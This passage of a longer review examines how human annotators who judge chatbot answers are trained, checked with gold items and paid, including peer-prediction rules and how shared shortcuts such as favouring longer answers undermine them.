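Feedback can give only the correct answer or also explain it. Raters prefer an explanation. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, they wanted immediate, concise feedback that explained specifically why a score was wrong. However, people don't always know what helps them learn.

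*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments with newly trained raters. Some received no feedback. Others received feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds of feedback improved accuracy, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation.

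This helps organisers, because a form is much quicker to complete. But nobody in these experiments received the correct score without a reason, so the reasons may have added nothing. Other raters supplied the correct scores and reasons as part of their normal work, which makes frequent feedback practical. But if those raters share a shortcut, they will pass it on with a plausible explanation.

Annotators can also be asked to write their own explanations. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of producing multiple-choice questions about a passage. The first group only wrote questions. The second also wrote one to three sentences explaining the reasoning behind each question and what made it difficult. The third and fourth groups received training and repeated feedback,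 which came mostly from other workers for the third group and entirely from experts for the fourth.

The training began with pairs of contrasting questions about the same passage. Workers chose the question that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or the one with more tempting wrong answers. In the first of two quizzes, they learned immediately whether they had chosen well. They then wrote their own questions and went through three more rounds of writing, feedback and selection.

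Nangia and colleagues wanted questions that were clear to people but difficult for AI models. They therefore measured how much more accurate people were than each of two models on questions where every human checker agreed. They also checked whether a model could guess the answer from the passage and the options without the question, which would suggest that the question contained a shortcut.

| Method | People's lead over the RoBERTa model (percentage points) | People's lead over the UnifiedQA model (percentage points) | Model's accuracy without seeing the question |
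|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9% |
| Writing with explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9% |
| Training, with feedback mostly from workers | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7% |
| Training, with feedback from experts | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0% |

Expert feedback produced the best questions on all three measures. Explanations didn't make questions harder for the models, and about 48% of a sample of 100 explanations were copies or near-copies of others. One worker wrote "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question", which would fit any question. Explanations may still have helped a little, since the questions in that group were harder to guess than those in the first group.

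McDonnell and colleagues, by contrast, found in their search-results study that asking workers to copy supporting text made their verdicts much more accurate. The two studies measured different things, but a copied excerpt has to come from the page being judged, whereas a worker can reuse a general remark for many items. Nangia and colleagues, who neither rewarded good explanations nor excluded people who wrote poor ones, suggest that explanations might work better with stricter screening.

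The experts' advantage over fellow workers is informative because both had nearly the same training. The experts agreed with one another much more when assessing questions (an alpha of 0.65, against 0.33 for workers). In the group that received mostly workers' feedback, the questions became harder mostly after the first round, the only one that experts had assessed. However, across the full sets of questions, the two feedback groups' questions were almost equally difficult for the models. The experts' advantage appeared mainly among questions with unanimous answers, and each group had fewer than 300 of these.

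Selection again complicates the comparison with untrained workers, because only a fifth of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round of writing, and they may have been better from the start. The method was also expensive, at $3.76 per question, or $4.23 including the experts' time, compared with $1.75 for writing alone. Writing a good question is also a different skill from judging a chatbot's answer, though both require knowing what makes one text better than another.

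Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) reported a large gain from a similar combination in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*. Their workers labelled the facts stated in sentences, such as where someone was born. Under a method called gated instruction, workers took an interactive tutorial, had their mistakes corrected as they practised, and were admitted only if they did well. An AI model trained with the resulting labels reached an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.40 without crowd labels. F1 combines how many of the facts a model finds with how many of its findings are right. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tutorial, the corrections or the selection.

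### Short training for judging AI text

Brief training may do little when the task is hard. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people to distinguish texts by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, from texts written by humans. Untrained people did no better than chance on stories, news articles and recipes. The researchers then tried three kinds of short training: detailed instructions, examples with comments, and pairs of human and AI texts to compare. The best result was 55% accuracy, and the improvement was not significant across the three types of text.

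One reason may be that these people had no reliable rule to learn. A stiff style or a spelling mistake can suggest either a human or a machine author, and current models write far better than GPT-3, so trainees would probably find even fewer reliable clues now. Criteria such as accuracy, by contrast, give an annotator something definite to check. Still, the experiment gives organisers reason to doubt that a page of examples will turn someone into a good judge of AI text.

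### Which parts of training help with new cases?

Practice with immediate, correct feedback has the best evidence behind it. It is central to frame-of-reference training. People who received it in Attali's 2016 experiment scored new essays well, although selection explains some of that result. In the study by Nangia and colleagues, expert feedback helped people write better questions about new passages, and feedback from less consistent judges helped less. An organiser with a small budget should therefore probably spend it on getting the practice answers right before paying for group discussions.

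The case for giving annotators reasons is weaker than it looks, because most successful training provides both reasons and correct answers, so the reasons may not explain the success. Logically, reasons should matter most when several rules would give the right verdict on a practice item. For example, an annotator who learns only that the shorter of two answers won might conclude that brevity counted. Explaining that the longer answer lost because it invented a source rules that out. Contrasting examples can also rule out wrong interpretations without an explanation, and the experiments on rule learning suggest that comparing examples helps people look past surface features. But researchers have mostly tested this with simple shapes and school subjects.

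Some studies of training, like the one with robot videos, tracked only consistency from round to round, which can also improve when raters share a habit. Raczynski describes a 1998 study in which Weigle found that 16 essay raters became more consistent after training but still differed in how severely they scored.

An AI company could learn more by randomly assigning new annotators to receive the correct answer alone, the correct answer with a reason, or the correct answer with a reason and a similar-looking item that has the opposite answer. Everyone would then judge the same 20 new conflict items, mixed with ordinary ones. If annotators average about 70% on the conflict items, and their underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 32 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. The company would have to count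 everyone who started the training, including those who would normally fail, or it would again confuse the effect of training with the effect of selection.

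## How does a bonus for passing change an annotator's effort?

A bonus for passing gives annotators a reason to take care, but only about as much care as they need to pass. Economists study such arrangements with a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here, the company) pays an agent (the annotator) for work whose quality depends on effort the principal can't see. The company announces how it will pay, and the annotator then decides how hard to work.

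*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to people who judge chatbot answers. It represents an annotator's effort as a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version, θ is the share of items the annotator judges carefully, and the annotator tosses a coin for the rest. In another, θ multiplies the difference between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, so choices become more random as effort falls.

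The company estimates θ from *n* gold items by finding the value that makes the annotator's answers most probable. If careful annotators always match the reference answers, someone with effort θ gets (1 + θ)/2 of the items right on average, so a score of 85% gives an estimate of 0.7. The company pays each annotator a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark. The annotator chooses the θ that best balances expected pay against the burden of effort.

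### Why more checking can mean less effort

Suppose the company pays a bonus of $10 to anyone who gets at least 70% of the gold items right. Guessing is free and gives an accuracy of 50%. Reaching a higher accuracy *p* takes effort that the annotator values at 40(*p* − 0.5)² dollars, so 75% costs $2.50 and perfection costs $10. The annotator knows all this and chooses *p* to maximise

10 × P(at least 70% of *n* gold items right) − 40(*p* − 0.5)²

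| Gold items | Accuracy that pays best | Chance of missing the bonus anyway | Expected bonus minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 18% | $5.30 |
| 50 | 78% | 6% | $6.20 |
| 500 | 74% | 1.5% | $7.50 |
| 5,000 | 72% | 0.4% | $8.10 |

An annotator with an accuracy of exactly 70% would miss the bonus almost half the time, so it pays to keep a margin against bad luck. With 500 gold items luck matters less than with 50, and the annotator can afford a smaller margin. (With only ten, luck matters so much that extra care does less for the chance of passing, which is why the best accuracy is slightly lower than with 50.)

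A companion paper by an overlapping team, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explains the pattern with a curve. The reward for a little more effort is greatest near the pass mark and falls away on both sides, in roughly the shape of a bell. More gold items make the bell taller and narrower. The annotator stops just above the pass mark, at the point where a further improvement would cost more than it adds to the expected bonus. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues work out, the margin above the pass mark is

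√[(ln *n* + 2 ln *W* + *k*) / *n*]

where *W* is the bonus and *k* depends on how costly extra effort is. The bonus enters only through its logarithm, so a bigger one buys surprisingly little. In the example, doubling it to $20 raises the best accuracy from 78% to 80% with 50 gold items, and from 74% to 75% with 500.

Raising the pass mark works better. With 500 gold items, a pass mark of 74% brings the annotator back to about 78% for the same $10. More checking therefore helps if the company raises the pass mark as its measurements become more precise, but reduces effort if the pass mark stays the same.

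The model omits an important possibility, that careless annotators use a shortcut instead of making random mistakes. In the running example, always picking the longer answer is right 70% of the time. With ten gold items, an annotator who does this can expect $6.50 without any effort, compared with $5.30 for the best level of care. With 50 gold items, the shortcut earns $5.70, and the best level of care earns 50 cents more. With 500, the difference in favor of care is more than $2.

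### How fast the risk of failing shrinks

If annotators always put in enough effort to keep their accuracy above the pass mark, their chance of failing would fall exponentially as the company added gold items. In the example, someone who stayed at 78% accuracy would miss the bonus about 6% of the time with 50 gold items and less than one time in 50,000 with 500. An annotator who puts in less effort because the test is longer still misses it 1.5% of the time.

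Liu and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They consider pass-or-fail bonuses that lead the annotator to choose the effort the company wants, and ask how small the variance of the result (pass or fail) can be. Under the best such bonus, it shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(*n* log *n*)

and they construct a case in which no pass-or-fail bonus does better. By this formula, going from 50 gold items to 500 cuts the risk of failing to about a quarter, close to what happens in the table.

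Most people dislike gambling with their wages, so an annotator who may lose the bonus through bad luck will want higher pay to accept the job. Liu and colleagues find that the company's loss, compared with an ideal in which it could observe effort directly, shrinks at the same slow rate. Earlier economists found an exponential rate for agents who choose among a few fixed levels of effort, but an annotator can always be slightly more or less careful.

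Pay that rises steadily with measured accuracy does better here. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the company's loss under such pay shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and that no other form of contract can make it shrink faster. In the example, paying 22.4 cents for each percentage point of accuracy would make 78% the annotator's best choice whether the company used 50 gold items or 5,000, provided the annotator doesn't mind risk. The company could lower the base wage to keep total pay the same. But Liu and colleagues point out that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the lowest effort an annotator will choose.

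### Do workers really aim for the pass mark?

Few people could calculate these margins, and annotators can't if they don't know how many gold items there are. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who want a reasonably high probability of passing but may not fully understand the rule used to judge them. Some might work harder than necessary to be safe, while others might give up.

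One experiment suggests that crowd workers don't closely adjust their effort to the threshold for earning a bonus. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), workers proofread text for a base payment, and some groups could earn a bonus of twice that amount by reaching a quality threshold. Thresholds of 25% and 75% both improved the work compared with no bonus. The researchers suspect that any threshold in between would have had a similar effect, although workers aiming only for the bonus would be expected to do much less under the lower threshold.

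The work of people given a 100% threshold didn't differ significantly from that of people without a bonus or of the 75% group. The researchers suggest that some workers gave up because they thought they couldn't earn the bonus. The model also allows for giving up. In the example, perfect accuracy takes effort equivalent to $10, the whole bonus, so an annotator who had to get every item right would gain nothing by trying.

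### An experiment with two kinds of gold item

Liu and colleagues also tested gold items on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

For 45 people, the gold items were two realistic pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The researchers compared accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs between people who got both gold items right and people who missed at least one.

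| Gold items | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic items separated better from worse annotators more sharply than the instructed items did, as Liu and colleagues expected. One reason may be that careful annotators can fail instructed items. In one, a user asked how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, and an added sentence told annotators to select the reply that explained how. Someone who compared the two replies carefully but overlooked that sentence would have chosen the safer reply and lost the bonus.

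The difference between the two gaps is only about four points, though, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test. With 45 people in each group and seven ordinary pairs per person, the standard error of that difference is at least about five points if mistakes are independent. The result fits the idea that realistic gold items work better, but a repeat of the experiment could easily give the opposite result.

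The experiment also shows that the gold items separated stronger annotators from weaker ones, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone try harder. People who did well on the gold items did well on the other pairs, which would have happened even if the bonus had no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that realistic items had a stronger influence on behaviour, but everyone could earn the same bonus. Without a group who judged the same pairs for no bonus, the study can't show what the bonus changed.

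### Gold items that a reward model finds easy

The model implies that gold items should have certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. Certainty matters because a coin toss and a careful choice look much the same when careful people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* measures how much one item reveals about effort by its Fisher information:

*c*² / (1 − *c*²θ²)

Here *c* is 1 if careful annotators always give the reference answer and 0 if they split evenly. For an annotator who is careful 80% of the time, an item that careful annotators always get right gives about nine times as much information about how often they are careful as an item that careful annotators get right 75% of the time.

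Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find clear items cheaply. The model estimates the probability that people would prefer each answer in a pair, and the company keeps the pairs where this probability is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs whose probabilities were furthest from 50%. They suggest that human experts then check the selected pairs.

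This method yields clear items, but it may favour items that annotators can also get right with a shortcut. In the earlier example, the reward model that learned from a mixed team assigns a probability of 90% to the more accurate answer when it is also the longer one, but only 57% when it is shorter. A company that used this model and kept only the pairs with the most certain predictions would throw out every conflict item, so an annotator who always picked the longer answer would get full marks.

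The 90% match with recorded preferences doesn't rule this out, because the people who made those choices may have favoured length too. Even in the Prolific experiment, each gold pair contained one reply that discouraged the user's harmful plan and one that offered help. An annotator could have passed by looking for the discouraging reply without thinking about how dangerous the other was.

A company could instead sort the candidate pairs by whether the longer answer is better, then choose clear pairs from both groups. It would have to use something other than the reward model's certainty, such as fact-checking, to find the clear pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

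### Effort moves to whatever the company measures

Gold items usually test only part of an annotator's job. For example, they may test which answer the annotator prefers but not whether the written critique is useful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why paying for the part a company can measure may make the work worse overall.

One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to drop activities the test doesn't cover, such as encouraging curiosity, and to drill pupils in basic skills. Some teachers have cheated. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

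In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If both matter, the best reward for measured effort is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of the same effort on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose that every extra hour spent on choosing answers takes half an hour from writing critiques, and that an hour on critiques is worth twice as much to the developer. The formula then gives zero. The company should pay no bonus for accuracy, even if it can measure accuracy perfectly.

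Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case in which the work is worthless unless the agent puts some effort into the unmeasured task. If the agent cares only about total effort, any reward for the measured task leads them to put all their effort into it, so a fixed wage is best. This depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption for many annotators but not for someone choosing answers at random.

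A company can pay bonuses to some annotators and not others. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should group tasks into jobs by how easily it can measure them. One team could check facts and earn a bonus for accuracy, while another judged open-ended answers for a fixed wage. The same reasoning applies if annotators can recognise gold items, because the rest of their work is then unmeasured.

### When the annotator can see an AI's answer

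Many annotation tools show the annotator an AI's suggestion to check or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that paying for accuracy works worse in this setting as the AI gets better. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and an annotator who makes effort *e* catches its mistakes with probability *q*(*e*), the final answer is right with probability

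1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))

When *p* is small, the annotator can accept every suggestion and still score well. Suppose full effort costs the annotator 50 cents an item, half effort costs 12.5 cents, and half effort catches half the mistakes. To make half effort worthwhile, the company has to pay $5 for each correct answer if the AI is wrong on 10% of items, and $50 if the AI is wrong on 1%.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer. This includes bonuses for random gold items, because the AI gets most of those right too.

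Their solution is for the company to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a small share of items and pay a bonus each time the annotator corrects one. With the same costs as before, planting mistakes on 5% of items and paying $10 for each correction would also produce half effort, at an average of 25 cents an item, and the AI's own accuracy would no longer matter. A planted mistake is in effect a conflict item for the shortcut "accept the suggestion".

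The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI has made in the past. They tested the method only on simulated annotators who respond to pay as the theory assumes. The method is also harder to apply to annotators who secretly consult their own chatbot. The company can't alter that chatbot's answers, so it would have to look for items that such chatbots tend to get wrong.

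### When can a score reward learning instead of gaming?

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out exactly when a scoring rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. In the model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, some of which the evaluator wants to encourage. The evaluator sees only the scores. Activity *j* contributes to score *i* at a rate α*ⱼᵢ*.

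Whether the evaluator can encourage an activity depends on how cheaply other activities can replace it. For each unit of effort on the wanted activity *j*, Kleinberg and Raghavan look for the smallest total effort that would do at least as well on every score:

κ*ⱼ* = minimum of Σ*ₖ* *yₖ*, where Σ*ₖ* α*ₖᵢyₖ* ≥ α*ⱼᵢ* for every score *i*, and no *yₖ* is negative

If κ*ⱼ* is less than 1, people can get the same scores with less effort by doing something other than the wanted activity, and no rule that rewards higher scores will make them choose it. If κ*ⱼ* equals 1, a rule that rewards a suitable weighted sum of the scores will lead them to put all their effort into the wanted activity.

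With a single calibration score, the condition is that studying the criteria must raise the score at least as fast as anything else the annotator could do. Suppose an hour of study adds four points and an hour of memorising leaked answers adds six. Forty minutes of memorising then raises the score as much as an hour of study. Changing the size of the bonus can't alter that, and changing the pass mark can't either, because the quickest way to raise the score is also the quickest way to reach any pass mark.

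A second score can help even if annotators can game it too. Suppose the company also scores annotators on new items, where an hour of study adds four points and an hour of practising a shortcut adds five. Each trick raises one score faster than study does, but matching an hour of study on both scores would take 40 minutes of memorising plus 48 minutes of practising the shortcut. Study is therefore the better use of time if the company weights the scores sensibly. If each hour keeps adding the same number of points, equal weights work, but memorising raises the total fastest once the old items count for more than two thirds of it.

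Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how quickly each activity raises each score. A company would have to estimate this, perhaps by giving some recruits an extra hour with the guidelines and others an extra hour with old test items, then comparing their results. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people know which activities help. An annotator who believes that longer answers are better may respond to a bonus by applying that belief more carefully.

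## Can honest judgement be rewarded when no correct answer is known?

Bonuses tied to gold items need reference answers, which an organiser may not have. Peer prediction instead pays annotators by comparing their reports with other people's reports on the same items. The original method, proposed by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser in 2005, paid people more when their reports helped to predict someone else's. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that the organiser had to know in advance how people's opinions were related. Much of the later work tries to remove this requirement.

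The simplest rule, output agreement, gives a fixed reward for every match with another annotator. The ESP Game, in which two players labelled the same image, worked this way. If a match earns one point, two careful annotators in the running example, who agree on 74.5% of pairs, earn an average of 0.745 points per pair. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer earn one point per pair, as do two who always click the first answer without reading anything.

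Paying for agreement can also penalize people who know more than the crowd. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this but is paid to match the others should still answer "Florida".

### Subtracting the agreement that guessing would earn

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for clicking without reading. Their rule pays for a match on a shared item, then subtracts how often the two annotators would match if their answers had nothing to do with the items. It estimates this from other items, using different ones for each annotator:

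payment = *A* − [*f*₁*f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)]

Here *A* is 1 if the two annotators agree on the shared pair and 0 if they don't. The terms *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the fractions of the other pairs on which each annotator chose the first answer. In the simplest version, an annotator gains a point for matching a colleague on the shared pair and loses a point if their choice on a second pair matches the colleague's choice on a third.

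| What both annotators do | Points per pair for simple agreement | Points per pair under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always click the first answer | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge carefully | 0.745 | 0.245 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 1 | 0.5 |

People who always click the first answer now earn nothing, because they agree as often on unrelated pairs as on the same pair. But those who always pick the longer answer earn about twice as much as the careful annotators. The longer answer comes first in half the pairs, so their verdicts vary, and the rule subtracts only 0.5 for agreement across unrelated pairs. On average, the rule pays the numerator of Cohen's kappa, so it has the same weakness.

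Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their rule, meaning that no annotator can earn more by changing approach while everyone else stays honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more, even if annotators differ in ability. But they assume that someone who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss. An annotator who compares lengths makes almost no effort and is right 70% of the time, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Careful annotators would have to be right every time to earn the same 0.5 points as those who compare lengths.

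### Scales with more than two steps

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule handles only two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain why it can fail on a longer scale. If one person gives an essay 1 out of 5, the chance that a colleague gives it a 1 rises, and so does the chance of a 2. When only exact matches count, both can earn more by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

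Their solution, called Correlated Agreement, starts by calculating a number for every combination of scores *i* and *j*:

Δ*ᵢⱼ* = P(*i* and *j* on the same item) − P(*i*) × P(*j*)

If the number for a pair of scores is positive, two people give that pair more often than chance would produce, and the rule counts it as a match. A 1 and a 2 would typically match, while a 1 and a 5 would not, so annotators gain nothing by merging neighbouring scores. In the model, no strategy earns a higher average reward than honest reporting, and answering without looking earns nothing. With enough items, the organiser can estimate these numbers from the reports.

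The problem seems to be common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 scores that students on an online course platform had given one another's work. The condition under which exact matching is safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible scores and for none of those with more. Developers who ask annotators how much better one answer is than another will probably have the same problem. When annotators have only two choices, Correlated Agreement gives the same payments as the earlier rule, including 0.5 for always picking the longer answer.

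Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks people for an answer and a forecast of how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than forecast. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee of rewarding honesty requires a very large number of people to answer each question. AI developers often hire only three to five people per question.

### A shortcut that everyone can see

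In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed that this weakness is general. An earlier version, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), is subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". The researchers note that a student who glances at an essay can see its length, formatting and grammar without judging the argument. Earlier proofs had assumed that people could observe only what the organiser wanted to know about each item.

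Their argument concerns any rule that calculates pay from the reports alone, without prior knowledge of how opinions are distributed. People's honest opinions of quality agree to some degree, but an easily judged feature, such as length, might produce exactly the same pattern of agreement. Reports based on length would then look just like reports based on quality, so the rule would have to pay the same for both. Because judging quality takes more effort, for every such rule there are situations in which all the annotators would prefer to use a shortcut like length.

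Shnayder and colleagues accept the objection, but work out that their rule is safe when honest evaluation earns more than any other way of answering could. That can happen when people agree closely about quality and see the feature that takes less effort to judge less clearly. But length is about as easy to agree on as any feature, and the condition fails in the running example, where honest evaluation earns 0.245 points and another way of answering could earn 0.5.

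What pays best for one annotator depends on the colleagues. These are the average payments under the corrected rule in the running example:

| | Colleague judges carefully | Colleague always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator judges carefully | 0.245 | 0.14 |
| Annotator always picks the longer answer | 0.14 | 0.5 |

If an annotator's colleagues judge carefully, judging carefully earns 0.105 points more than picking the longer answer, so it is worthwhile unless the effort outweighs that gain. But if more than about 23% of colleagues pick the longer answer, picking it too earns more, even before counting the effort of careful judgement. Rewarding simple agreement has the same threshold, because the correction subtracts 0.5 points from both kinds of annotator.

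Annotators can all come to favour longer answers without agreeing to do so. Those who want to match their colleagues may each notice that the longer answer is the safest guess, and those who sincerely believe that longer answers are better will see payments that seem to confirm it.

### Checking a few answers instead

Gao and colleagues recommend that a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, judge a random share of the items. Annotators earn money for matching the trusted answers on those items and a fixed amount for everything else. Other annotators' reports no longer affect anyone's pay, so a shared shortcut helps only as far as it matches the trusted answers. Hidden gold items work in much the same way.

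Gao and colleagues prove that, under natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction rules they examined for the unchecked items never lets the organiser check fewer items. These rules include those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. With peer prediction, the organiser has to overcome the reward for using a shared shortcut as well as the annotators' reluctance to make an effort.

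Suppose careful judgement costs an annotator 10 cents more per pair than comparing lengths, and the annotator is paid $10 for matching a trusted answer that is always correct. A careful annotator is right 15 percentage points more often than one who picks the longer answer, and so earns an average of $1.50 more on each checked pair. Checking 6.7% of pairs is enough to cover the extra 10 cents per pair.

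Suppose the organiser also applies the corrected peer rule to the unchecked pairs, at a dollar a point. On those pairs, annotators earn 50 cents each if everyone picks the longer answer, but 24.5 cents if everyone judges carefully. The organiser must check about 20% of pairs before a careful group earns as much as one that uses the shortcut.

Gao and colleagues minimise the number of checks and ignore the size of the rewards. This makes sense for grades or points but less for wages, where a large bonus for a rare check costs money and makes pay unpredictable. Dasgupta and Ghosh argued that doing enough random checks to motivate people wastes effort. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's own model, even a tiny chance that the colleague is a trusted, honest judge rules out essentially every equilibrium except careful work. But that model leaves out shared shortcuts. In the running example, if everyone else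 picked the longer answer, careful judgement would pay better only if an annotator had at least a 77% chance of meeting a trusted colleague.

Gao and colleagues describe a compromise that de Alfaro and colleagues suggested in 2015. Students form a hierarchy, and teachers check only those at the top. Everyone else earns rewards by comparison with the layer above. If the top layer is careful, the next layer gains by being careful too, and so on down the hierarchy. The students need to know which layer they are in. An organiser who used this scheme for AI feedback would also have to make sure that the top layer didn't judge by length.

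### Paying for what the shortcut leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck try to reward honest judgement without trusted answers. They assume that people who judge carefully also know what a careless colleague would say. For example, someone who has read an essay closely can usually tell whether it is long and well written. The organiser can therefore ask for these superficial observations as well as a judgement of quality, and pay for the judgement according to what it adds to them.

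Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with ten people grading an essay. In 80% of cases, the essay's quality and its writing style are either both good or both bad. They measure how much one person's reports reveal about a colleague's. Someone who looks only at length and writing style provides nearly 99% of the information that a full evaluation would, so a rule that paid for total information would pay barely 1% more for reading for quality. When they count only what the reports reveal about a colleague's opinion of quality, beyond what the colleague's observations of length and writing style reveal, the full evaluation provides 2.8 times as much information as the superficial one.

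To apply the same idea to the running example, the organiser sorts the pairs by whether the first or the second answer is longer, then calculates expected agreement separately within each group. When the first answer is longer, annotators who judge by length always choose it. Their actual and expected agreement are both 100%, so subtracting one from the other gives them a score of zero. Careful annotators choose the first answer in 64% of these pairs, which gives an expected agreement of 53.9%. They score 0.745 − 0.539, or about 0.21 points, only slightly less than before.

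This is the best reply to the objection, but it relies on demanding assumptions. The organiser has to know which observations people can make with little effort, or learn this from many reports. If the organiser groups the pairs only by length and annotators share a liking for a confident tone, judging by tone will still be rewarded. Careful annotators may also be poor at guessing what careless ones think. A lawyer, for example, might not realise which mistakes a layperson would find persuasive.

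At least two people must also find careful judgement worthwhile. In the running example, a careful annotator whose colleagues all pick the longer answer earns nothing, because the colleagues' answers never vary within a group. In the essay example, careful reading adds so little information that Kong and Schoenebeck must give it a weight of about 424, compared with 0.56 for writing style. Even then, under the cheapest scheme that works, only the two people who find careful reading easiest choose to do it. A weight this large would also magnify any error in estimating the information from real reports.

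### Methods for preference data

People may disagree about which chatbot answer is better because they have different tastes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing annotators with themselves. The organiser shows some pairs twice and counts how often an annotator gives the same verdict. In their model, the chance of this is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully, and δ allows for careful people changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful repeats the same verdict 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time.

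Liu and colleagues argue that expert checking takes too many samples. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, they estimate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's verdicts to tell reliably whether the annotator took full or partial care, because many pairs have no clear winner. Testing annotators with repeated pairs took fewer samples over a wide range of conditions, and it doesn't penalise unusual tastes.

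But the model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or who remembers their earlier choices, would repeat every verdict and appear more careful than the careful annotators. An organiser could detect the length rule by changing which answer is longer, without changing the relevant facts, before showing the pair again.

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a rule for paying annotators who compare answers. It relies on the fact that preferences usually form a consistent order, and it doesn't require two people to judge the same pair. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. One colleague compares a third answer, C, with B, and another compares C with A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The annotator gains two points if C beats B but loses to A, loses two points if both results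 are reversed, and otherwise gets nothing.

Under the model's assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy gives a higher reward. But ranking answers by length also produces a consistent order. If everyone does this, the annotator earns about 0.67 points on average, because C's length falls between the other two a third of the time. Careful annotators who are right about each pair 85% of the time earn about 0.33. The model leaves out effort, and including it would widen the gap.

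Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, selected partly because their tastes fitted the model. More than 75% of these people would have received positive payments for their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. This is encouraging evidence that the rule can detect random answers, but the test didn't cover people who all use the same shortcut.

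The most recent proposal, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), covers annotators who rank several answers at once. An annotator gains one point for each pair of answers that another annotator puts in the same order and loses one for each pair they order differently. Chen, Feng and colleagues assume that everyone's opinion is more likely to reflect the true order of any two answers than to reverse it. If the other annotators are honest, an honest report gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a dishonest one. That is useful when annotators dislike risk or need a minimum score to keep their jobs.

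The rule subtracts nothing for blind agreement, so annotators who all submitted the answers in the order they saw them would get full marks. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each annotator to prevent this. Shuffling would stop annotators from coordinating on position, but they could still coordinate on length. Two people who both ranked three answers by length would earn the maximum three points, while two who agreed on 74.5% of pairs would earn about 1.5. Rephrasing might help if it made different answers longer for different annotators, but it could also change which answer was best.

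### Experiments with people

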